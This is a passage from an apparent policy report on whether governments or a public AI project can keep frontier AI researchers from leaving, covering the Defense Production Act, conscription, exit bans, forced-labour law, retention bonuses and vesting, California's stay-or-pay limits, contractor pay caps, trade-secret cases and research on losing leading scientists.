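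The president's separate power in the same provision to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" probably does not let the government make a researcher stay. A government lawyer could argue that it does, because the employment exclusion applies only to the power over contracts. But Congress, which added the word "services" in 1991, is unlikely to have excluded employment from one power and then allowed the same result by adding one word to another. A court would also try to avoid a reading that raised a Thirteenth Amendment problem. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and that courts are sceptical when officials find vast authority in ambiguous text.

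Rozenshtein was writing about a threat made in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he might invoke the Act unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms for using its model, Claude. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a respectable argument for access to the existing model without the company's contractual restrictions, and a weaker one for making the company retrain it. Either order would be addressed to the company, so even if the government won the argument about retraining, Anthropic would still need engineers willing to do it.

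The Act does let the president set up a pool of industry executives to call into government service in the interest of national defence, but its members are volunteers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It also says that most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and that a House bill would extend them for five years while confining the priority power to declared emergencies. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reported that the administration was still planning to use the Act in October, in that case to increase fuel production.

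### Conscription

Military conscription is the main exception to the rule against forced service. The Supreme Court held in 1918 that a draft is not involuntary servitude. A government could in principle draft a researcher and post her to an AI project. The US Army similarly sent soldiers with scientific and technical training to Los Alamos during the Second World War as part of its Special Engineer Detachment.

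The existing American draft system would be poorly suited to conscripting frontier researchers. The draft ended in 1973, and Congress would have to restore it. Registration covers men aged 18 to 25, so it would exclude the head of pretraining because she is a woman and probably also because of her age. People on temporary work visas are exempt, and a frontier lab employs many of them. Draftees would normally serve only two years on active duty. Congress could change all of this, but a law aimed at a few hundred named AI experts would look more like seizing a company's staff than raising an army.

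Conscription would also replace a researcher's employment contract with military service, so she would take orders from officers and the lab would lose her as an employee. The Army could post her back to the lab, but she would then be doing compulsory work for a private company's profit, which would invite a constitutional challenge.

The threat of a draft has often been more useful to governments than the draft itself for retaining workers. In both world wars, American draft boards excused men who did essential civilian work, and a man who left such work could lose his exemption. This can keep people in a job without a court order, but only if they are liable for service and believe military service would be worse than staying.

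### Wartime job controls

Britain went furthest among the democracies. The Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940 allowed the government to require people to place themselves and their services at its disposal. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour, could direct almost anyone to a particular job. Under his Essential Work Orders, which began in March 1941, workers in listed firms could not leave, and their employers could not dismiss them, without an official's permission. In return, workers got a guaranteed wage. The orders eventually covered several million people. From late 1943, the government also chose some conscripts by lot to work in coal mines instead of joining the forces.

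The United States relied on controls over hiring. Its War Manpower Commission required many workers in essential industries to get a statement of availability before another employer could hire them. Workers could still quit, but might then be unable to get a job at another war plant. In January 1944, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law that would have gone further. The House and Senate passed different versions of a weaker bill in 1945, but the Senate rejected the final compromise that April, so Congress did not give the president power to conscript civilian labour during the war.

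The American system would be the easier one to copy. Congress could bar any company that received government computing or contracts from hiring the public AI project's researchers without a release. This would amount to a noncompete imposed by federal law, so California's ban on noncompetes would not block it. It would not stop researchers from retiring, going abroad or starting a company with private money. Wartime controls also had the support of people who could see the emergency and expected it to end, and a public AI project might have neither advantage.

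### Stopping people from leaving the country

China has expanded its powers over people who might take technology abroad. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) describes border rules that took effect on September 15, 2026. The government can bar citizens from leaving if they violate technology import or export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. It can also keep someone in China for six months to three years after they return if they committed a crime abroad that endangers national security. China's internet regulator responded to public alarm by saying that the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

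China's published rules do not single out AI researchers, and the evidence that it restricts them as a group comes from the press. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) repeats a report from May that the authorities had stopped senior AI engineers from travelling abroad, amid fears that Western companies were poaching them. The report may well be right, but it does not establish how many people are affected, whether the instructions are written down, or how someone could appeal. Vague rules could still discourage a researcher from asking about a job overseas.

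An exit ban doesn't stop a researcher from changing employers within the country. A Chinese engineer who can't fly to California can still move from one company in Hangzhou to another. A similar ban in the United States would not have stopped either of the two researchers who left Google in June 2026, because both were joining other American companies. A ban would be more relevant to an international project if the concern were losing people to a hostile state.

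Democratic governments would find such bans hard to defend. The US Supreme Court has treated travel abroad as a constitutionally protected liberty since *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), although it later allowed the government to revoke the passport of a former intelligence officer who was exposing American agents. In Europe, Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to leave any country, with exceptions for national security and other public interests. Britain has not ratified the protocol.

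In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man whom Russia had refused a passport for foreign travel for years after he stopped working on secret aerospace projects. The court found a violation and pointed out that he could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country. The same objection applies more strongly to restricting an AI researcher's travel, because the researcher can explain a training method over an encrypted call.

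### Forced-labour rules for an international project

A project owned by several countries would have to respect treaties on forced labour as well as national law. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) oversees, defines forced labour as work that someone has not volunteered for and does "under the menace of any penalty". A job that someone took voluntarily can later become forced labour, so the ILO's supervisory experts expect workers to be able to leave after reasonable notice.

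The convention's exceptions are narrow. Compulsory military service is exempt only if the work is purely military, which would be difficult to show for a general-purpose model that also wrote business software. Another exception covers emergencies, such as war or disasters that threaten the population. The ILO's experts understand an emergency as a sudden event that needs immediate action, so a ten-year research programme would not fit, though governments racing to build advanced AI might want to call it one. The United States has not ratified this convention, but it has ratified the ILO's 1957 convention, which forbids forced labour as a way of mobilising workers for economic development.

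Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which would apply at a site in London or Paris, also prohibits forced or compulsory labour, with exceptions for military service and emergencies. The European Court starts from the ILO's definition, then asks whether the burden on the worker is disproportionate. In *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), an army doctor wanted to resign about nine years before his required service ended, and the state demanded roughly €107,000. The court accepted that a state may recover some of what it spent on an officer's training. But it found a violation because the authorities had put him under too much pressure by insisting on immediate payment while his challenge was still pending.

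Under the Greek case, an international project could offer researchers fixed terms and ask for reasonable notice. It could probably also recover a fair share of real costs from those who left early, but it could not safely threaten them with prison or financial ruin.

### Getting work from someone who wants to leave

Even a government willing to break these rules might keep researchers in their jobs without getting the research it wanted. In January 1942, miners at Betteshanger colliery in Kent went on strike over pay for a difficult coal face. Strikes were illegal, and Bevin's job controls gave the state the power to keep miners in their jobs. The authorities prosecuted about a thousand men and imprisoned three union officials. But the country needed coal, and the strike continued until the government negotiated a settlement with the imprisoned officials. It then released them, and few of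 the other men ever paid their fines.

Coercion can, however, produce first-rate engineering. Stalin's secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design bureau, where he led the development of the Tu-2, a successful bomber. But Tupolev and his colleagues had good reason to fear labour camps or execution, they could hope to earn their release, and many of them wanted their country to be able to defend itself. No democratic government could or should reproduce those conditions.

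It is also easier to tell whether a bomber flies well than whether a researcher is holding back ideas. If a court or a ministry somehow made the head of pretraining stay, she could attend every meeting, answer questions truthfully and finish her assigned tasks, but never mention her best idea for the next model. Her managers could not prove she had held it back, because they would not know it existed.

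They would also have to decide how much access to give her. David Greenglass, an Army machinist at Los Alamos, was under military discipline when he passed details of the atomic bomb to Soviet agents. He acted out of political sympathy, but a researcher angry at being held against her will has a motive too. A cautious lab would take away her access to the model's weights, and she could then do very little of the work the government had kept her for.

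## Can pay hold researchers for a fixed period?

A court will not order a researcher to stay until a particular date, but money can persuade her to. Labs promise pay that she keeps only if she is still there on that date. This incentive disappears once the date passes or a rival offers to replace what she would give up.

### Four kinds of retention pay

The simplest way to retain a researcher with pay is a bonus at the end of a fixed period. Suppose a lab promises its head of pretraining $2 million if she still works there in December 2028. If she leaves a day early, she gets nothing. The bonus gives her a stronger reason to stay as the date approaches, because a few more weeks of work will earn her the whole sum. A rival can offset the bonus by promising her the same $2 million when she joins.

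A lab can also pay a researcher the bonus up front and require her to repay it if she leaves before an agreed date. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) describes sign-on and retention bonuses of this sort. New hires often prefer them, since they may be giving up a bonus somewhere else. By the time the researcher wants to leave, she may have spent the money or paid tax on it, so owing $2 million can worry her more than losing a future bonus. A rival can give her the money to repay it. If nobody does, the lab has to collect from a former employee, perhaps in court.

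Shares that vest over time are the main form of retention pay at AI labs. The lab grants a researcher shares that become hers in instalments over several years. If she leaves, she keeps the vested shares and forfeits the rest. Many companies add a cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. A rival can offer its own grant to replace the shares she would forfeit, and the cost depends on how the lab's share price has changed since her grant. If the price has risen tenfold, unvested shares that were worth $1 million at the start are now worth $10 million, and the rival has to match that. If the price has fallen, she loses little by leaving.

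Vested shares do much less to keep people in their jobs. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) profiles Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months because he thought the AI labs were tremendously overvalued. He still holds $700,000 of equity that he considers overpriced and may be stuck with.

Under a deferred-pay agreement, a researcher receives part of her salary or bonus years later. This holds her only if she loses the money by leaving, and even then a rival can replace it as easily as it can replace a bonus. The law firm Mayer Brown's *A Deeper Dive Into California’s New Limitations on “Stay or Pay” Clauses* (2026) explains that US tax law sets strict rules on when the parties choose to defer pay and when the employer pays it. If they break those rules, the worker owes tax immediately, plus a 20% penalty and interest.

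### California's limits on repayment

In 2025, California passed AB 692, a law against stay-or-pay terms, which make a worker repay money or pay a charge if the job ends early. It took effect on January 1, 2026, for contracts signed from that date, but a second bill, AB 1697, has since suspended it for all of 2026. The governor approved AB 1697 on September 30, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1697* (2026). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), applies the limits only to contracts signed on or after January 1, 2027, and makes any pending claim about 2026 moot.

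From that date, a California employment contract may not require a worker to pay the employer a debt because the job has ended. It also may not let the employer start or resume collecting a debt for that reason, or charge the worker a penalty, fee or cost for leaving. The law's examples include quit fees, the cost of hiring a replacement, lost profits and visa costs. The ban on charging for visa costs would protect a frontier lab's many visa holders. A term that breaks the rule is void as a restraint on working, like a noncompete.

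Repayable bonuses remain lawful if they don't depend on specific job performance and the lab meets all of these conditions:

- The repayment terms are in a separate agreement from the main employment contract.
- The lab tells the worker that she may consult a lawyer and gives her at least five business days to do so.
- The repayment period lasts no more than two years from the day she receives the money, the debt carries no interest, and the amount falls in proportion to the time she has served.
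- She can choose to receive the bonus at the end of the period instead, with no duty to repay it.
- She owes the money only if she chose to leave or the lab dismissed her for misconduct.

Suppose a lab pays a researcher a $6 million bonus, and she must repay a prorated share if she leaves within two years. If she resigns after nine months, fifteen of the twenty-four months remain, so she owes $3.75 million.

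The original law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 692* (2025), exempted only bonuses paid "at the outset of employment", so Mayer Brown warned in March that repayable bonuses for existing staff carried a heightened risk. AB 1697 removed those words, so a lab can use the exemption for someone who joined five years ago. This is a large gain for employers, because labs usually want to pay retention bonuses to people they already employ.

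AB 1697 also exempts recruitment and retention bonuses that a government agency funds through a grant, provided that the repayment terms comply with the grant and don't exceed the service it requires. This exemption has no two-year limit, so a public AI project could in principle fund a four-year repayable bonus. But the text refers to a grant, and the project would pay its lab under a contract. Officials who want to use the exemption should therefore consider a separate grant programme.

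A worker can sue over a forbidden term and recover her legal fees plus her actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater. She can also get a court order against the employer. A $5,000 award means little to a frontier lab. The lab loses more because the term is void, so when she leaves, it can't recover the bonus it paid her.

Some uncertainty remains about agreements signed in 2026. In *California's TRAP Reset*, written shortly before the governor signed the bill, Rosenquist asks whether amending such an agreement in 2027 would create a new contract under the new rules. She also expects workers to challenge 2026 agreements under other laws. A lab that rushed to sign three-year repayment terms this month would be taking a risk.

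California's limits on repayment terms do not seem to affect shares that vest, or bonuses paid, at the end of a fixed period. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it arguable that losing pay a researcher has not yet earned differs from having to hand money back, but no court appears to have ruled on this. Having researchers forfeit unearned pay if they leave early is still safer in California than requiring repayment, and the lab does not have to collect a debt.

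### What it costs to keep her as her shares vest

Suppose the head of pretraining has $10 million in unvested shares, which vest in equal monthly instalments over two years, or about $417,000 a month. A rival offers her $16 million over two years, also in monthly instalments. Assume her salary would be the same at either company, share prices don't change, and the rival's offer stays open on the same terms.

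If she receives the offer today, she can earn $10 million over the next two years by staying or $16 million by leaving, so the lab has to add $6 million to match. If she receives it a year from now, she will have only $5 million left to vest, and the lab will have to add $11 million. Each month she stays raises the cost of matching the offer by $417,000. The table compares this with a single $10 million bonus paid at the end of the two years.

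| Months served | Shares still unvested | Cost of matching the offer: monthly vesting | Cost of matching the offer: one bonus at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 1 | $9.6 million | $6.4 million | $6.0 million |
| 6 | $7.5 million | $8.5 million | $6.0 million |
| 12 | $5.0 million | $11.0 million | $6.0 million |
| 18 | $2.5 million | $13.5 million | $6.0 million |
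| 23 | $0.4 million | $15.6 million | $6.0 million |
| 24 | None | $16.0 million | $16.0 million |

The unvested sum is also what a rival must pay to buy her out. A rival could therefore wait a year and offer $11 million, which would leave her $6 million better off, as $16 million would today.

The single bonus looks better for the lab until the last day, when it stops giving researchers a reason to stay. If the lab gave all twelve of its key people the same bonus date, rivals would know when to recruit them. The lab could avoid this by staggering the dates, or by paying each bonus when a training run ends instead of on a fixed day.

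If the project needs her only for a short time, the lab may be able to keep her for much less than it would cost to match the whole offer. The rival would pay her $667,000 a month and her present shares bring her $417,000, so she gives up $250,000 for each month she delays the move. If a training run will end in three months and the rival is willing to wait, the lab can keep her until then for about $750,000.

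Labs normally grant new shares every year so that the unvested sum doesn't run down. To keep it at $10 million, this lab would need to grant her $417,000 of new shares in the first month. The grants would then have to rise as the new shares also began to vest, and would settle at about $10 million a year, twice what her shares cost the lab now.

### What the government will reimburse

The lab can pay her whatever it likes, but a US agency will reimburse her pay only up to a cap. The $487,000 limit in the Los Alamos contract comes from a government-wide cap that Congress set in 2013 and that rises each year with average labour costs. The White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024) gives the official figures of $646,000 for 2024 and $671,000 for 2025. The usual government notice had not appeared for 2026, so the consultants Shire and Buchanan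 applied the formula in the statute and calculated a cap of $695,000 in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* (2026).

The cap applies to the total of one employee's salary, bonuses, deferred pay and some pension contributions for the year. A $500,000 salary therefore leaves at most $195,000 under the cap for retention pay. If the lab matches the $16 million offer after twelve months and spreads the extra $11 million over two years, it pays an extra $5.5 million a year, at least $5.3 million of it from its own funds. If all twelve key people received similar offers, matching them would take about $64 million a year from the lab's own funds, while its fee for the whole contract is $40 million.

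The agency's head may make narrow exceptions to the cap for scientists, engineers and other specialists when the agency would otherwise lose access to their skills. *31.205-6 Compensation for personal services*, the FAR's rule on contractor pay before the recent overhaul, requires the agency to consider how much public money each person would receive and what they do. An AI project seems nearly ideal for this exception, but agencies have been slow to use it. GAO found in 2013 that the Defense Department had not created an exception under an earlier version of the law, though the cap was then high enough that this made little difference. No agency used the current exception in fiscal 2014 or 2015, according to *FAR Council Finalizes Rule Capping Allowable Compensation for All Employees*. An official who signed an exception for a researcher earning $8 million a year would also have to defend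 it to Congress.

To be reimbursed, pay within the cap must also be reasonable for the work, and officials may compare it with what similar companies pay for similar commercial work. This comparison should help an AI lab, because its competitors pay so much. The government reimburses a bonus only if the lab and the employee agreed on it before she did the work, or if it follows from an established plan.

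The rule excludes pay that depends on changes in a company's share price, such as stock options. The government can reimburse ordinary shares, but only at their market value when the lab set the number of shares. If $1 million of shares grows to $10 million, the $9 million gain is not a contract cost. People often stay at a successful lab because of this growth. It costs the taxpayer nothing, but it depends on the lab's commercial prospects, which a demanding public contract could damage.

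The government also won't reimburse retention bonuses that a lab introduces because its ownership or control is changing or may change. The Defense Department's *231.205-6 Compensation for personal services* (2026) similarly excludes bonuses above normal salary that are part of restructuring after companies combine. A government that began its project by taking control of a lab would probably want to offer such bonuses, and would need to fund them some other way, perhaps as part of the purchase price.

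A statute sets the cap, so officials can't remove it by rewriting the regulation. It applies to US executive agencies, so an international body that signed contracts in its own name could set a different limit if its member governments agreed. Contractors told GAO in 2013 that a lower cap might lead them to move staff from government work to their commercial business.

### What labs offered in 2025 and 2026

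Companies rarely confirm what they pay individual AI researchers, and the largest figures come from competitors or unnamed sources. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was trying to keep his staff, said on a podcast that Meta had offered them signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that only a few senior people could get such sums, and that they weren't simple signing bonuses.

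The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. He might receive as much as $100 million of it in the first year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta made Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, an offer that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch stayed at the start-up at first but joined Meta in October 2025. His pay there has not been confirmed.

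The most reliable pay figures are much smaller. Companies must state salaries when they apply for US work visas, and Business Insider found that Thinking Machines listed base salaries of $450,000 to $500,000 for technical staff in early 2025. These filings leave out shares and bonuses, the parts of pay that keep people from leaving.

OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by promising special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, The Verge reported in August 2025. The awards were payable every quarter for two years and worth millions of dollars for some recipients. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern about fairness is real, because a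 lab that gives one researcher an extra $11 million gives her eleven colleagues a reason to seek outside offers.

Competition has also weakened vesting terms. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had ended its six-month cliff, so that new employees' shares would start vesting at once. This helps the lab recruit people who fear leaving with no shares if the job goes badly, but it also makes it easier for them to leave within the first six months. A public AI project that insisted on long cliffs would ask researchers to accept terms that a leading private lab has dropped.

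### Paying a company for its leaders

A rival can also pay the company instead of negotiating with each researcher. It licenses the company's technology or buys a minority stake, and hires the founders and best staff as part of the deal. In June 2025, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, for a 49% stake. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work. A month later, Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, and licensed its technology. Google confirmed the hires and the licence; the $2.4 billion price comes from press reports. In December 2025, the chip company Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, reportedly for $20 billion.

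The danger for a public project is that the contractor lab may willingly agree to a licence or share sale in which the buyer also hires its best people. The lab's investors could collect several billion dollars, and the departing researchers could have their unvested shares paid out. The government would still have a contract with the lab, but few of the people it had wanted would remain there. A key-personnel clause might not help, since the researchers would formally be resigning. But the lab, unlike the researchers, decides whether to make the licence or share sale, so the project could require the contracting officer's approval before the lab agrees to any deal in which the other side also hires key people.

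Such deals don't guarantee that the buyer will keep the person either. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for a licence from the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal that brought its co-founder Noam Shazeer back to Google. Many people saw him as the main reason for the deal, but he moved to OpenAI less than two years later.

### How many people stay

Two sets of figures compare the leading labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) uses software to track the careers of more than 650 million professionals. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that SignalFire counted how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same lab two years later. Fortune (2026) reports the data firm Zeki's figures on how many researchers and advanced engineers each lab hires for every one who leaves.

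| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Zeki's ratio depends as much on hiring as on retention. If two labs each lose fifty people, and one hires 100 while the other hires 1,100, their ratios are 2 and 22. DeepMind's ratio has fallen from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, which could reflect slower hiring, more departures or both. In June, *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts about whether DeepMind could stay at the forefront after losing several senior people. Such doubts can lead more people to leave, whatever the lab pays.

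SignalFire's figures are more useful for planning, although they cover all kinds of employees and predate Meta's offers in the summer of 2025. If the twelve people in the contract left at the same rate as the average new hire at these labs, two to four would leave within two years. Assuming each decides independently, the chance that all twelve would stay is only about 7% even at Anthropic's rate, and about 0.5% at Meta's. A government should therefore expect to lose some of the people it names, however well the lab pays them.

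The figures don't show that high pay fails to keep people, because pay was only one of many differences between the labs. Fortune (2025) reported, also from SignalFire's data, that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. SignalFire thought some of this was to be expected, since Anthropic was the fashionable new company. Engineers may also have expected Anthropic's shares to rise further, which is a financial reason to move even if the salary is no higher.

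### Whether rich researchers still respond to pay

Many frontier researchers are already wealthy. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reported in June that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out US$14 billion. A $6 million bonus for staying would make a researcher with $1 million in savings seven times as rich, but it would add only a tenth to the wealth of one who already has $60 million. Economists often assume that equal percentage gains are equally attractive. On that assumption, a lab would have to offer the wealthier researcher $360 million to tempt her as much as $6 million tempts the other.

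Studies of other groups suggest that wealth matters less than this arithmetic implies. In a 2017 study of Swedish lottery winners, David Cesarini and three colleagues found that winners reduced their yearly earnings by only about 1% of the prize. Someone who won $1 million would typically earn about $11,000 less a year. Most winners kept working, but few were as rich as a senior AI researcher, and the study did not test whether a bonus could have kept them with a particular employer.

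Evidence on chief executives is more relevant. Torsten Jochem, Tomislav Ladika and Zacharias Sautner studied more than 700 American companies that let stock options vest early, mostly to avoid an accounting charge. Voluntary departures among their chief executives roughly tripled. Unvested pay had apparently been keeping many of them in their jobs, even though they were already well off. However, chief executives have fewer comparable jobs to move to than leading AI researchers do, so rivals were probably less eager to replace the unvested pay they would lose by leaving.

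Deitke's case also suggests that very large sums still work on some people, since he reportedly changed his mind when Meta doubled its offer. But nobody appears to have measured how retention pay affects wealthy AI researchers as a group. Wealth also weakens a rival's offer, because another $16 million means less to a researcher who already has $60 million, so her other reasons for choosing a lab matter more. She can also easily afford to retire or take a long break, so a lab may lose her even if it has matched every outside offer.

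## What does a researcher take away, and what can the project keep?

When a researcher leaves, the lab keeps her files, her code and the models she helped to train, but she takes what she has learned and can legally use much of it for a competitor. The harm to the project depends on how much of her knowledge the lab has in writing and how well her colleagues can work without her.

### Files, know-how and working relationships

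The head of pretraining in the earlier example leaves behind much written knowledge, including source code, experimental results and model weights (the numbers a model learns during training), which a competent successor can read or run. But she also has tacit knowledge, or know-how that people use but have not written down. When a training run starts to go wrong, she may be able to tell from the shape of a graph that the cause is faulty hardware rather than bad data, though she could not have listed in advance every graph she would recognise.

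The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed British laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded using published papers alone. The successful ones had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some of these people withheld details, but others did not know which details of their own design mattered.

jhallard describes frontier AI in similar terms. Experiments sometimes work extremely well for reasons nobody can explain, and researchers make important decisions under time pressure, partly by instinct. jhallard therefore thinks a government could seize a lab's data and code and still not get much of its most valuable knowledge.

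A team's working relationships are also valuable. The head of pretraining knows whose warnings to take seriously, and her colleagues know which problems are urgent enough to wake her. If she leaves alone, she and the lab both lose these relationships, because they exist only while the people work together. If five of them join the same rival, it may gain most of these relationships.

### What the law protects after she leaves

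In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A lab's method for training a model would easily qualify. Knowledge of a failure could too. If the lab spent $50 million learning that a promising method stops working at large scale, rivals would benefit from knowing that. But it is nearly impossible to prove that a former employee has used her knowledge of a failure, since she can use it just by avoiding the method.

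Researchers also sign confidentiality agreements, which continue after the job ends. California courts will not enforce one broad enough to keep someone out of their profession. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce confidentiality terms that would have effectively barred a specialist in computerised trading from working in his field.

An invention assignment gives the employer ownership of what an employee invents on the job. California lets employees keep inventions they make entirely on their own time, without the employer's equipment or trade secrets, unless those inventions relate to the employer's business or result from their work for it. At an AI lab, most of a researcher's ideas about AI would relate to the business. Her ideas after she leaves are normally her own. In *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court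 applying California law voided a contract term that claimed inventions a designer of artificial surfing rides made after leaving his employer.

### Why California won't bar the new job

The lab might argue that the head of pretraining, however honest she is, can't do the same job for a rival without using the lab's secrets. Lawyers call this the inevitable disclosure doctrine. California rejected it in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), on facts that were quite favourable to the employer.

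Douglas Whyte was a vice-president of sales at the lock manufacturer Schlage. LexPlug's *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Company* recounts that he accepted a similar job at its competitor Kwikset on June 3, 2000. Two days later, before resigning, he took part in confidential meetings for Schlage with Home Depot, which accounted for 38% of Schlage's sales. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. The California Court of Appeal still refused to bar him from the new job, because Schlage had to prove actual or threatened misuse of its secrets and could not infer it from what he knew.

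According to WilmerHale's *Narrowing of Trade Secret Protection under California Law*, the court saw the doctrine as a noncompete that a judge imposes after the fact, without the employee's consent or payment from the employer. Under that reasoning, an AI lab could forbid a researcher to reveal its secrets, but it couldn't stop her from working for someone else just because she remembers them.

Many other states accept the doctrine. Mondaq's *How Far Can Employers Go To Protect Their Trade Secrets* cites *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is closer to California's position. Under the Act, a court cannot bar someone from taking a job, and it can restrict how they do that job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because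 of what they know.

### Lawsuits over departing engineers

*Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020) concerned a start-up that Apple considered buying but decided not to. Proskauer's *Hooked Media Group, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2020) reports that three of Hooked's most important employees, including its chief technical officer, then left to work for Apple. Hooked sued and lost. Clark Hill, a law firm, explains that Apple's recommendation system resembled Hooked's, but the court thought the engineers had merely drawn on knowledge and skills from their old jobs. The court held that an employer can't sue former employees merely for using what they know in their next job, in a passage quoted in The IP Press' *Did Apple steal the trade secrets of a startup?* (2020).

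Hooked also claimed that the makeup and skills of its engineering team were a trade secret. The claim failed because Hooked had disclosed most of this information to Apple without a confidentiality agreement. A lab negotiating with a public project should get such an agreement before it identifies its best researchers. The agreement would not make the researchers' abilities a trade secret, however, because an earlier California decision, cited in vLex's *Employment Law Commentary*, held that employees' talents and qualities are not trade secrets.

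Elon Musk's AI company xAI also failed in its lawsuit against OpenAI. Its first complaint alleged that employees had taken source code and other secrets to OpenAI, and the amended one focused on a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed the case in June 2026. She considered it routine to ask job candidates about their past work and found no sign that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential.

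xAI did better when it sued Li himself. In September 2025, Judge Lin temporarily barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor after xAI accused him of copying its files. OpenAI maintains that he never worked there, and Li denies wrongdoing. That suit was still pending when xAI lost the other one. Copying files can also be a crime. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft for taking documents about the company's AI chips and data centres.

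These cases give a departing researcher a strong reason to leave her laptop behind and little reason to decline the job.

### Classified research

A government could classify part of the project's research. The US executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it, if disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. A training method the lab developed under the contract could meet this test, but one the researcher had learned earlier at another company generally would not, unless the government had gained control of it.

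Classification adds criminal penalties that don't depend on the lab's willingness to sue. Someone who gives national defence information to an unauthorised person can face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. People with access to classified material also sign a nondisclosure agreement, which normally binds them for life. Unlike a key-personnel clause, it is a promise the researcher makes directly to the government.

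The US Supreme Court enforced a similar promise in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained classified information, but the court still let it take his profits. Snepp's agreement restricted what he could publish but not where he could work. A researcher with the same duties can resign from the project and immediately join a rival, provided she does not take the classified methods with her.

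In practice, a researcher who leaves may find it hard to separate a classified method from the general skill she gained by using it. A cautious rival might keep her off pretraining work for a while, which would make her less valuable to it and perhaps lower its offer. Secrecy also makes the project more dependent on her. Losing one of only four people allowed to know how a method works is far more serious than losing one of forty, and her successor may wait months for a clearance.

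### What happens when leading scientists disappear

Economists have measured the effect of losing leading scientists by studying deaths and political dismissals. Ordinary resignations are less informative, because people often leave when the work is already going badly.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, compares the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similar scientists who had not died. After the deaths, the first group's publications, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Output fell most among co-authors who worked on closely related topics, whether or not they worked near the scientist who died, so they had probably been relying on that scientist's ideas.

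*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) is more relevant to a lab because most of its inventors worked in companies. Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell linked American tax and patent records to find inventors who died at sixty or younger. Eight years after the death, surviving co-inventors produced about 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, and earned about 4% less than comparable inventors. The loss was concentrated in close teams. Other colleagues at the same firm had no similar decline, which suggests that the co-inventors mainly lost the value of working together.

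Fabian Waldinger studied how the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwanted scholars affected German universities. His *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed were no less productive after losing even very good colleagues in their departments. But his *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) found that losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's overall output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10% of its buildings to wartime bombing reduced it by 0.05. The damage from bombing faded, but the damage from dismissals lasted for decades. This suggests that a public project that owns all its chips could still suffer lasting damage if its researchers leave.

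Suppose the head of pretraining works closely with ten people. If each became 5% to 8% less productive after she left, the lab would lose 0.5 to 0.8 of a researcher's output each year. At Jaravel's 15%, it would lose 1.5 researchers' output, though that figure is for eight years later and the project may not last that long. If she did as much useful work as five of her colleagues, most of the loss would be her own work, and a good successor could replace at least some of that.

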